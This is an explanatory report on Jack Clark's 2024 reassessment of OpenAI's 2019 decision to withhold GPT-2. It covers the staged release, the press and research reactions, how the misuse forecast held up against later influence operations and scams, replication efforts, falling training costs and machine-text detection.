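# Jack Clark's reassessment of OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2

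## What OpenAI withheld in 2019 and how Clark defended it

GPT-2 is a text-generating language model that OpenAI, a San Francisco research lab, announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI released a small version that day but withheld the full one, saying people might misuse it. AI labs usually published a paper, the code and the trained model together, and OpenAI's departure from this practice started a dispute about openness, hype and risk that lasted most of the year. OpenAI released the full model in November.

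Jack Clark, a former journalist, was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and one of the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement. He reassessed the decision to withhold the model in "GPT2, Five Years On", an essay in the 3 June 2024 issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 375*. By then he had co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He concluded that OpenAI had identified the right dangers but misjudged their timing and severity, and that withholding the model had probably spurred others to build and release their own.

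### The model

A language model estimates which words are likely to come next in a text, and writes by repeatedly adding a likely word. In *Better language models and their implications*, the 2019 blog post announcing GPT-2, OpenAI said it had trained the model only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To filter for quality, it used only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training. The parameter count is a rough measure of a model's size, and GPT-2 had more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT.

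GPT-2 could continue an opening passage in the same style, whether it was a news report, a product review or fiction. It usually took a few tries to get a good sample. OpenAI said about half the samples were reasonable on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical subjects. It repeated itself, changed the subject without warning and sometimes described fires burning under water. It could also answer questions, summarise and translate at a basic level, without being trained for those tasks. It scored 63% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, compared with a previous record of 59% and a human score above 95%.

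It is not obvious from those figures why OpenAI was cautious. Clark said in 2024 that the team was impressed by a set of curves showing that GPT-2's ability rose with its size, across versions from roughly 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI was also starting the research that later became known as scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the size, data and computing power that go into it. The team therefore expected that anyone could get stronger models by making GPT-2 bigger. GPT-3 and ChatGPT grew out of that research.

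Clark was recalling this five years later, knowing how things had turned out, but documents from 2019 support a good part of it. In its February announcement, OpenAI hypothesised that performance would improve further with more computing power and data, and wrote that it expected its security concerns to grow over time. In his June statement to the House Intelligence Committee, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), Clark noted that larger models tended to produce longer and more coherent text. Still, the scaling argument was scattered across the February post, and the list of possible harms described what people might do with "these models" without giving dates or model sizes.

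### The release, step by step

In February OpenAI withheld the training dataset, the training code and the weights of the full model. Weights are the trained values of a model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. OpenAI did publish a technical paper, code for generating text and the smallest model, and it released larger versions over the next nine months.

| 2019 | Parameters, as first stated | Approximate share of the full model |
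|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 8% |
| May | 345 million | a quarter |
| August | 762 million | half |
| November | 1.5 billion | all |

OpenAI later revised its parameter counts slightly upward without changing the models, so *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article on the August release, lists the February model at 124 million.

The name "staged release" for this sequence dates from May. In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and had given no schedule for the larger models. In its May update, it defined staged release as publishing a family of models gradually, with time after each step to study the effects. OpenAI judged the 345-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full one, and added that many groups could already train something similar. It also began sharing the two largest models privately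 with partners in AI and security research. When Clark described the policy to Congress in June, he presented the February release as its first stage. That fairly describes what happened, but the published record does not show that OpenAI had such a plan in February.

### What the announcement said

In the post, OpenAI said it was withholding GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Elsewhere in the post, it described the concern as deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It listed four malicious uses it could imagine, from misleading news articles to spam. OpenAI called both the decision and its public discussion of it an experiment, and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

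OpenAI also did not claim that it could contain the technology. It acknowledged that some researchers already had the means to reproduce the results, but said that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the AI community more time to discuss the implications. It pointed to biotechnology and computer security as fields with long-running debates about responsible publication, and hoped that GPT-2 would serve as a case study for AI. OpenAI was therefore arguing both that releasing the full model might do harm and that AI researchers would some day need rules for publishing risky work and ought to start practising. The second argument holds even if GPT-2 itself was harmless.

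The phrase "too dangerous to release", which has followed GPT-2 ever since, comes from the press coverage and does not appear in OpenAI's post. In *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, published in the *Independent* on 15 February, Cockburn (2019) attributed the judgement to OpenAI in the headline and opening sentence, but none of his quotations from the lab contains the phrase. He also reprinted the sample OpenAI had showcased, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and mentioned that the software had reportedly needed ten attempts to produce it. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* used the same phrase in its headline that week and also attributed it to OpenAI.

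The Next Web traced the wave of such stories to an email that OpenAI had sent to selected journalists under embargo, meaning they agreed not to publish before a set time. Half of the email concerned GPT-2 and half the ethics of releasing language models in general, and headline writers conflated the two. OpenAI replied that it had been unsure whether GPT-2 was safe but had never known it to be dangerous, and that its concern was with text generators as a class. Clark took a similar position in an interview quoted in The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?*, saying that OpenAI was not sounding the alarm yet but might after two or three more years of progress.

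OpenAI came close to calling GPT-2 dangerous when it refused to publish the full model and gave malicious use as the reason, so journalists had some basis for the phrase "too dangerous to release". But their headlines left out OpenAI's doubt and the word "experiment", and later headlines didn't restore them. *AI deemed 'too dangerous to release' makes it out into the world* (Griffin, 2019) still used the phrase when the full model came out in November.

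### Clark's case for the decision

Before moving into AI, Clark had spent about eight years as a technology journalist, some of that time at The Register, and he had firm ideas about how reporters would handle the story. On the day of the announcement, he and his colleagues Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage recorded *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a podcast interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Clark compared OpenAI to the maker of a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil on the grass. Most manufacturers would not open their press campaign with the leak, he said, but OpenAI had done so on purpose, because journalists thought the risks of AI got too little coverage and a lab willing to talk about them might produce a better discussion. He called this a hypothesis. Brundage added that other labs had held back results before, but OpenAI was new in explicitly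 giving misuse as the reason.

Clark sounded more worried when he spoke to the press that day. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), he said the team had quickly found it easy to generate "malicious-esque content". He predicted that within "one or two years" the technology would mature enough for people to use it for disinformation or propaganda. This forecast is much more definite than anything in the post, which gives no dates.

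By the time Clark testified to the House Intelligence Committee on 13 June, his account centred on uncertainty. He wrote that GPT-2's range of abilities had made the team increasingly concerned, but that they did not know how to gather systematic evidence about the threat or weigh it against the model's scientific value. They had chosen caution "despite being somewhat uncertain as to the threat", partly to start a conversation about publication norms and partly to create such norms by example. Staged release would let OpenAI watch how people used each version and revise its assessment of the risk. He described staged release and private partnerships as prototype norms that OpenAI was trying to "evangelize" among researchers and policymakers.

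In the same written testimony, Clark defended the policy but also warned that controlling the spread of AI capabilities is "difficult-by-default", because AI developers have strong incentives to share. His 2024 essay draws much the same lesson from GPT-2, so he already held this view in 2019. He told the committee in person that "science runs on openness" and that researchers had to preserve it while looking for other ways to release technology, according to the transcript, the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). Another witness, David Doermann, who had run a media-forensics programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, favoured openness with fewer reservations. When a congressman asked whether the algorithms behind deepfakes should be open-source, Doermann said yes, since adversaries would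 learn from them anyway and the public needed the tools.

Clark also asked the government to make its own measurements of AI progress, as OpenAI had already requested in the February post. He returned to the idea two weeks later in his second *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), before the House science committee, proposing something like a publicly funded weather-forecasting service for AI.

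Clark made his broadest defence in August, when OpenAI released the half-size model. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), he argued that if researchers ever built artificial general intelligence, AI as capable as people across the board, they would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research. If none existed, "you have to generate" the evidence yourself. On this view, withholding GPT-2 was a rehearsal that could be worthwhile even if nobody ever misused the model. That makes the argument hard to refute with evidence that GPT-2 was harmless, but it also makes the argument too broad, since it would justify withholding almost any model that looked like a step towards something bigger. It also leaves open whether other labs would learn the lesson that OpenAI meant to teach.

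### How people took it

In 2024, Clark called the approach "extremely unpopular" and grouped the complaints into three kinds: that it was strange marketing for a trinket, that it insulted academic norms and the "Open" in OpenAI's name, and that it came from young people making claims about a world they did not understand. All three are easy to find in the reactions from February 2019.

Matt Gardner, a researcher in natural language processing, made the marketing charge in a tweet that The Next Web reproduced. He wrote that journalists had seen the large model before publication and that no researchers he knew of had, and he concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". The facts behind the charge are accurate. OpenAI did let reporters try the full model, and Clark's lawn-mower comparison openly describes a press strategy. Gardner and Clark disagreed about the strategy's purpose, and the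 record is not enough to establish OpenAI's motive.

In a tweet quoted by Packt, the engineer Chip Huyen asked whether researchers had to "sacrifice transparency in the name of safety" and whether this was a step towards "Closed AI". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, developed the objection in detail, fearing that other private labs, which already had commercial reasons for secrecy, would use OpenAI's example to justify publishing less. EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison of its decision to "responsible disclosure". In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw keeps quiet until the vendor has fixed it, and then publishes. No vendor can patch fake text, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publication.

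Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the charge of naivety most sharply. He joked that every new human being can also spread fake news and conspiracy theories, and asked whether people should therefore stop having babies. The joke leaves out OpenAI's actual worry, which was scale, since a program can produce text far faster than any person. EFF made the complaint more seriously, pointing out that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks but nothing resembling a rigorous assessment, and in 2024 Clark largely agreed.

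Not everyone in the field was hostile. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, could not decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he reasoned that release would bring malicious use sooner, but withholding the model would leave people with fewer defences. He also reported that academics had mostly dismissed the model as nothing special. He thought they were missing the point, since laypeople he spoke to were stunned by it.

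Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the decision outright in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He mainly feared astroturfing, or faking grassroots support, which GPT-2 could make easy by writing endless varied comments on any side of any issue. He conceded that someone would probably put an equivalent model online within months, but he supported OpenAI anyway because he thought researchers should work out their rules on a case with modest stakes before they faced one with high stakes. Clark made the same argument in August. By then Huyen had softened too. She told MIT Technology Review that staging the release had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

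## How well the misuse forecast held up

In February 2019, OpenAI said that people might use models like GPT-2 to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or faked social media posts, or automate spam and phishing, in which deceptive messages trick people into giving up money or passwords. It added that there might be other malicious uses it could not yet anticipate.

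Clark wrote in 2024 that "everything we listed here happened", though mostly with much better systems released far later. The team had expected the misuses to be imminent and significant. He now thought they had been further away and, "at least so far, less significant than we thought", though he ended that sentence with a question mark. He wrote that people were using AI for all four purposes, but that the internet "still has integrity". He thought the list had missed the most disruptive use of language models, which was producing low-grade content to make money online. He did not consider this malicious, and he gave no figures for it.

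All four predicted misuses occurred, but they were easy to predict because people were already doing all four things by hand in 2019, and it was very likely that some of them would eventually use better software. Clark's claim about significance is hard to check, because OpenAI never published how significant it expected the misuses to be. The closest thing to a testable prediction is the "one or two years" that Clark gave MIT Technology Review in 2019, but that estimate concerned only what the technology could do. In the same article, Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, doubted that the technology would matter much. "You don't need AI to create fake news," he said, because people could easily do it themselves.

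### Where Clark thought the team went wrong

Clark compared forecasting AI risks to trading, where someone can be right about where a price is heading and still go broke before it gets there. He argued that people who understand a technology can often tell what it will make possible, but have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of the harm. He called this a big problem when people use those forecasts to justify present policy.

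He also thought the team had pictured the wrong culprit. They had asked what an "evil OpenAI", a group with OpenAI's skill and money, would do with the technology. Few such groups exist, he wrote, even in the more technical parts of intelligence agencies. Misuse spread when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for ordinary people to use. Clark saw the same pattern in synthetic images, where abuse rose after people built simple interfaces, such as the website thispersondoesnotexist.com and the tools around the image generator Stable Diffusion.

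Clark's remaining criticism was that OpenAI had no experiment to support its warning that people would use such models to impersonate others online. He thought this made the team's reasoning harder to trust or even understand. EFF had made much the same complaint the month of the announcement. Clark made an exception for news articles, because OpenAI could cite a study comparing synthetic articles with real ones.

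### The experiments of 2019

That exception gives the February decision too much credit. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, its public evidence of misuse was a set of hand-picked text samples and one proof of concept. The team had fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, training it further on just those texts, and could then have it write reviews for a chosen star rating and product category. This is relevant to faked content, but product reviews are quite different from political abuse on social media. OpenAI published no test of whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories, and nothing on phishing.

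Clark doesn't name the study he means, but it was probably by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch. OpenAI cited their work repeatedly in 2019. They began their surveys that July, five months after the decision, according to the methods appendix to Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*.

Kreps and McCain imagined a campaign in which a person writes the opening of a false story and GPT-2 supplies the rest. They described their experiment in a *Foreign Affairs* article, which Majalla republished as *Not Your Father’s Bots*. They gave GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a *New York Times* report about the seizure of a North Korean ship, generated 20 continuations and kept the three most convincing. Then they divided 500 people into four groups, one of which read the real article while the others each read a different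 synthetic version. The real article was credible to 83% of its readers, compared with 72% for the most successful GPT-2 text and 58% for the least successful. About a quarter of the real article's readers said they would share it on social media, and a similar proportion said the same of the least credible synthetic text.

The widely cited figure of 72% needs some caution. With about 125 readers per text, the 11-point gap between the best GPT-2 article and the real one has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Kreps and McCain had also discarded 17 of the 20 texts, some of them gibberish. This was a reasonable imitation of a propagandist with time to spare, but it does not show how good GPT-2's unselected output was. They used the medium-sized model, which OpenAI had released in May, so the result showed what people could already do with a public model and was not direct evidence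 for withholding the larger ones.

A later survey by Kreps and McCain dealt with some of these problems. It appeared in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the staged release. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and software removed stray advertisements, but nobody selected which stories to use. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity. Kreps and McCain combined these ratings into a credibility score out of 10.

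| Model size (revised count) | Readers who found hand-picked texts credible | Mean credibility score, unselected texts |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | about 66% | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | about 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | about 75% | 6.91 |

The medium model scored significantly lower than the two larger ones, which did not differ significantly from each other. Kreps and McCain expected that difference to become statistically significant with more respondents, since the full model produced somewhat more stories with top marks. Many readers noticed errors and explained them away. Others could not follow the story's logic, and one complained that in the text the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars. Some suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author.

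OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from this research in August and November 2019. In August, it cited the 72% figure among results that made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", in the same post that released the 774-million-parameter model. In November, it wrote that the scores made it more inclined to release the full model, because people found that model's text only slightly more credible than text from the model already available. The November reasoning is better, because once a nearly equivalent model is public, what matters is how much risk the next one adds.

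In their finished study, published in 2020, Kreps, McCain and Brundage reported that people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's news from human writing, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. Brundage worked at OpenAI, which had supplied early access to the model. The findings suggest one reason the forecast got the severity of misuse wrong. Producing convincing text was easier than changing readers' minds, at least with a single article on a subject about which most Americans already had an opinion.

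OpenAI's other main piece of misuse research came from the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Researchers there found that GPT-2 could produce ideologically consistent propaganda after fine-tuning on extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist). This research also came after February, and it showed that such misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group had tried it.

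### Who was likely to misuse GPT-2

OpenAI looked for attempts at misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues reported that people there had discussed misusing GPT-2, but that the discussion showed little technical understanding and had declined by mid-May. They attributed the discussion to press coverage of the launch. By November they had seen some talk of spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for putting either into practice. If they were right about the press coverage, OpenAI's warnings had briefly drawn the attention of the people it was worried about, though without much consequence.

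A search of public forums says most about people who talk in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, and divided potential abusers into three tiers by skill and resources:

- people with few skills and little money, who might act out of ideology or curiosity
- people with moderate programming ability, who could build a malicious product such as a spam tool
- "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as hackers working for a state.

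OpenAI thought state-backed groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and the hardest to observe. Several governments had experimented with the model, but OpenAI could not say for what purpose. It wrote that the threats from less skilled groups were "not as immediate as we previously thought". Getting GPT-2 to produce convincing messages consistently still took a lot of human supervision, and building it into a working spam or propaganda operation was slow.

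Solaiman and colleagues' main worry about unskilled users was that somebody would make the technology easy to use. Because GPT-2 was difficult to use, people had a reason to build a public service that produced synthetic text at scale. Solaiman and colleagues compared this with a deepfake app and with LOIC, a simple program for flooding websites with traffic, both of which had let people with little skill cause harm. They called such an interface "a substantial threat" but said it was hard to predict when it would arrive.

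Clark was one of the report's lead contributors, so much of what he presented as hindsight in 2024 had been published under his name nine months after the original announcement. By then the team had revised its view of how soon misuse would come and had identified simple interfaces as the thing to watch. His criticism of the "evil OpenAI" mindset applies well to February 2019 but only partly to November. The 2019 report lacked his later doubt about the top tier of actors, since its contributors still assumed that sophisticated states would be the most likely to use a raw language model.

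### The misuses since 2024

Clark had fresh evidence for the phrase "less significant than we thought" when he published his essay. A few days earlier, OpenAI had described several covert influence operations that had used its models. Ben Nimmo, who investigated them for the company, told Michigan Public (2024) that none had relied on AI-generated content alone. He said AI helped the operators write more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem of getting the material in front of people in a believable way.

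Cheaper writing is still an advantage, and it was the one OpenAI stressed in 2019. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports on a study of a Russian-backed propaganda site. The study found that AI tools let the site publish much more without making its articles less credible or persuasive. Because the site was a real operation, this is better evidence than a survey experiment that such models lower the cost of propaganda. The study does not show how many people the additional articles reached.

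OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published in February 2026, describes a group of accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, that used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments for accounts on X and Telegram. In the influence operations OpenAI examined, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded, as Nimmo had argued, that the popularity of the posting account mattered more than the use of AI.

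Faked social media content is now routine. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China, one of which wrote comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. The operators also invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate their logins, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report*. This matches the forecast of automated posting and, loosely, of impersonation. The effect seems to have been slight, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* called it "basically nothing".

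Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 are harder to dismiss. OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale, the first time it had reported influence campaigns it considered high-impact, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026). In the Iranian operation, people used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real news outlets published under the names of nonexistent journalists, according to *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (CNA, 2026). This comes close to the first item on the 2019 list. It also weakens the argument that AI cannot help with distribution, because the pitches helped the articles reach the outlets' existing readers.

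The Russian operation used a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators forged leaked documents with ChatGPT, but much of what the centre published was apparently original research by local employees who did not know whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI's severity rating applies to the whole campaign, so it does not measure the language model's contribution alone.

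The victims of fraud have been easier to identify. In its February report, OpenAI described a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers advertised a fake dating service to young men in Indonesia, greeted them with a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and passed them on to human operators who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages asking for larger and larger payments. Another group invented at least six law firms, posed as real lawyers and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and offered to recover money for people who had already lost it to other scams. The FBI has publicly warned about that scheme. OpenAI also found accounts, probably in China, whose users had drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts. The emails resembled the early stages of a phishing attack.

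These cases support Clark's lesson about simple interfaces and may extend it. The fake lawyers used ChatGPT mostly for translating their messages, and OpenAI had listed translation as a beneficial use in 2019. State-linked operators, whom the 2019 report placed in the most sophisticated tier, also typed requests into a consumer chatbot. One user connected with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on a campaign against critics of the government. That campaign did have some of the resources the "evil OpenAI" picture assumed, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on its own machines. ChatGPT refused to help the user plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, but later progress reports suggested that the group had gone ahead without it.

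Most of this evidence comes from a single company, which sees only the misuse it catches on its own services and grades the severity itself. OpenAI could not verify the romance scammers' earnings, which came from the scammers' own messages. Case studies also can't show how much fraud or spam would have happened without AI. They are enough to show that Clark's judgement now holds up better for some kinds of misuse than for others. It was reasonable in June 2024 and still is for most known propaganda campaigns, though the October cases are a serious exception. It is least secure for impersonation and fraud, where a scammer can severely harm a few hundred people without having to persuade the wider public.

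## Whether withholding the model achieved anything

OpenAI had hoped that withholding GPT-2 would limit replication at first and gain time for discussion. By November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues also hoped that researchers might use the nine-month delay to reduce the risk of misuse, and that the public might learn to "mistrust everything they read a little more".

OpenAI partly succeeded in slowing the model's spread. In August, it wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 since February, but that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Students at Brown University released one before the end of that month. The public therefore went without a full-size model for about six months, while organisations able to train their own waited less.

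### Whether the delay provoked rivals

Clark thought in 2024 that the delay had backfired. He wrote that OpenAI's slow release of GPT-2 had "just spurred a greater interest" in building and publishing comparable models, because people saw the lab depart from a norm and wanted to correct for it. He suspected that fewer people would have replicated the model if OpenAI had released it openly, since fewer would have wanted to "prove us wrong". His examples were OpenGPT-2, GROVER and Salesforce's CTRL.

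OpenGPT-2 fits Clark's theory well. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate. Two of them were master's students with no experience in language modelling, and they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to show that many others could do the same. They rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages linked from Reddit. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most test sets. They estimated that training took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied.

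Besides wanting to prove OpenAI wrong, they wanted other researchers to be able to build on the model and thought it would help people detect machine-written text. Still, they wrote that they were replicating GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released it, so an open release would probably have made their project unnecessary.

GROVER is a poor example of a counterreaction, because its developers copied OpenAI's caution. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built it to generate and detect fake news, and announced it in May 2019. They withheld the larger versions at first, studied how people might abuse the model, and gave other researchers early access. But they argued that their detection results supported releasing large models, and OpenAI accepted that argument only in part. Their work also made replication easier, because the Brown students built OpenGPT-2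 by modifying GROVER's code and barely changed its settings.

The evidence on CTRL is mixed. Salesforce designed it to give users more control, a research goal in its own right, through codes that steer the model towards a particular kind of text, such as a news story or a review. Salesforce also published an analysis of the social effects of such models, and Solaiman and colleagues described its decision to publish CTRL as a trial of a review process from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies. Richard Socher, one of CTRL's authors, had dismissed the idea that anyone needed AI to create fake news. His scepticism may have made Salesforce more willing to publish, but it does not show that the company built CTRL in response to OpenAI.

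The case of Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, complicates the theory further. He trained his own version of GPT-2 and announced that he would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Wanting to correct OpenAI might explain why someone in his position would start such a project, but it cannot explain why he kept the result private. The replication was difficult and inexact. In his technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he called Google's documentation a "Kafkaesque nightmare", and he didn't have all the details of OpenAI's method. He admitted in an *Addendum* that he had let training and test data mix, which made his published scores unreliable.

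Other groups had their own reasons to build large models. By August, NVIDIA, which makes chips for training AI, had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, more than five times the size of OpenAI's largest. It had an obvious commercial interest in showing that its hardware could handle big models, whatever OpenAI did with GPT-2.

These cases don't show how many replications would have followed an open release. OpenAI published a technical paper along with its warning, and the paper alone would have encouraged other labs to try the method. Some labs were probably going to build larger language models anyway. OpenAI also didn't name most of the groups it spoke to, so their motives are unknown, and any group that kept quiet isn't counted.

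Even if Clark is right about the number of replications, that number is a poor measure of access, because people don't need to replicate a model they can download. An open release in February would have given everyone the full model immediately, including people who could never have trained it, and might still have produced fewer replications. To show that withholding had backfired on its own terms, Clark would need evidence that it gave more people a comparable model, or gave it to them sooner, than an open release would have. None of his examples shows that. His theory is stronger as a claim that OpenAI's caution might have created lasting enthusiasm for open models in the longer term, but he offered no evidence for it beyond the releases of 2019.

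### What the fall in training costs proves

Clark also asked what good it would have done to constrain GPT-2-class models even if OpenAI had succeeded. This second argument does not depend on anyone's motives. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost $50,000 to train in 2019 and doubled it to $100,000 to be conservative. His rough estimate for 2024 was $250, which he doubled to $500. He concluded that "you cannot control a technology" whose cost falls more than a hundredfold in half a decade.

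Doubling both figures doesn't change their ratio, so the cost still fell 200-fold in five years. If it fell at a constant rate, it fell by a factor of about 2.9 each year (the fifth root of 200) and about 2.2 over nine months (2.9 to the power of 0.75). At that rate, a model that cost $100,000 to train when OpenAI announced GPT-2 would have cost about $45,000 nine months later, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in full.

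That drop would not have given many more people access to the technology. A university or company that could find $45,000 in November could often have found $100,000 in February, and a hobbyist could afford neither. At Clark's rate, the price takes more than four years to fall a hundredfold, from $50,000 to $500. In 2019, free computing power and other people's code probably mattered more than falling prices, as they did for the Brown students.

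Later training runs support Clark on the direction of costs, but the commonly quoted prices refer to different models. The day Clark's essay appeared, Willison (2024) commented on it in *GPT-2 five years later*, writing that it cost around $20 to train a "GPT-2 class" model from scratch. That figure probably comes from a run he had reported a week earlier in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024), which trained the smallest version of GPT-2 using software by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI had released that version on the first day, so its price doesn't show what it would cost to train the model that OpenAI withheld.

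Karpathy reproduced the full-size model in July 2024 for $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). He estimated that the original cost about $43,000 to train, assuming 32 of Google's AI chips ran for a week at $8 an hour each (quoted in Willison, 2026). His more recent results come from *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), a project for training small models cheaply. It aims to beat the full GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks rather than copy its size or design.

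| Date | Model | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Full GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | about $43,000 |
| May 2024 | Copy of the smallest GPT-2, 124 million parameters | about $20 |
| July 2024 | Copy of the full GPT-2 | $672 |
| January 2026 | Model that beats the full GPT-2's benchmark score | about $73 |
| March 2026 | Model that beats the full GPT-2's benchmark score | about $48 |

The March run took about two hours on a machine with eight NVIDIA chips, at $24 an hour. RepoPilot, a guide to software projects, lists a record of 1.65 hours set later that month, which would cost about $40 at the same rate. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credited better hardware, software, training methods and data.

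Clark's 2024 estimate was therefore somewhat optimistic for an exact copy. Karpathy's full-size run, a month after the essay, cost more than even the doubled figure of $500, and was only about 64 times cheaper than his estimate for the original. But the cost of a model of similar ability had fallen roughly 900-fold by March 2026. Karpathy calculated in January that it had been falling about 2.5-fold a year, enough to halve it in nine months. His figures and Clark's therefore lead to much the same conclusion about the delay in 2019.

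This is strong evidence that nobody could have kept GPT-2's abilities scarce for long by withholding one set of weights. OpenAI had said much the same in 2019, when Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" would not work from then on, because motivated groups could replicate the results whatever OpenAI did. But we can't conclude much from this about whether a short delay is worthwhile, because that depends on what people manage to do with the time. The evidence also concerns a fixed level of ability. By the time anyone could train a GPT-2 for $500, the most capable models were far stronger and more expensive, so high costs could still limit who could build them.

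### Whether the delay helped or slowed detection

One obvious use of the time was to develop tools that recognise machine-written text. But Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He said large language models were the best available tools for detecting their own output.

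OpenAI had tried to address this problem in May by publishing samples from all four sizes of GPT-2, along with a simple detector. Researchers could therefore train a detector on the full model's writing without the model itself. The simple detector had to sort an equal mix of web pages and GPT-2 samples, so guessing would have been right half the time. It was right 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. Accuracy on the largest rose to 93% when the model was limited to its 40 most likely options for each word, which makes the text more predictable.

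By November, OpenAI had a better detector that identified the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. It was based on RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text, and it outperformed detectors based on GPT-2 models of similar capacity. This counts against Cohen's claim that the best detector of a model's text is the model itself, although the GROVER team had found evidence for that claim.

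Other results in the same report support him. Detectors trained on text from small models did worse on text from larger ones, so it was risky to study only the models that OpenAI had released. Published samples of the full model's writing partly solved that problem but could not cover every way of using the model. A detector based on the original GPT-2 fell from 83–85% accuracy to 76% when OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews without updating the detector. Outsiders could not run that kind of test on the full model unless they became one of OpenAI's four research partners or trained their own model.

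The best detector also fell well short of the accuracy OpenAI thought necessary. In August, OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on many kinds of text, with very few false alarms. If a detector is equally accurate on human and machine writing, then out of a million posts written by people, it would wrongly flag 50,000 at 95% accuracy, 1,000 at 99.9%, and 100 at 99.99%.

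But platforms do not have to judge each text separately. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute found that GROVER missed most of the text from versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on extremist writing, but almost never mistook human writing for fake. So if GROVER flagged even 1% or 2% of the posts from a group of accounts, that would be reasonable grounds for suspicion. Platforms could also look at how quickly an account wrote or how many accounts shared an internet address. OpenAI expected such information to remain central to defence however good the detectors became.

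The delay gave researchers time to make progress on detection, but they did not produce a reliable defence before OpenAI released the full model. Much of that progress came from outside groups working with their own models or the smaller public versions of GPT-2. They might have done the same work, or better, with access to the full model. Cohen was right that withholding it hindered researchers, but neither he nor OpenAI measured how much, so his claim that it slowed countermeasures more than replication remains unproven.

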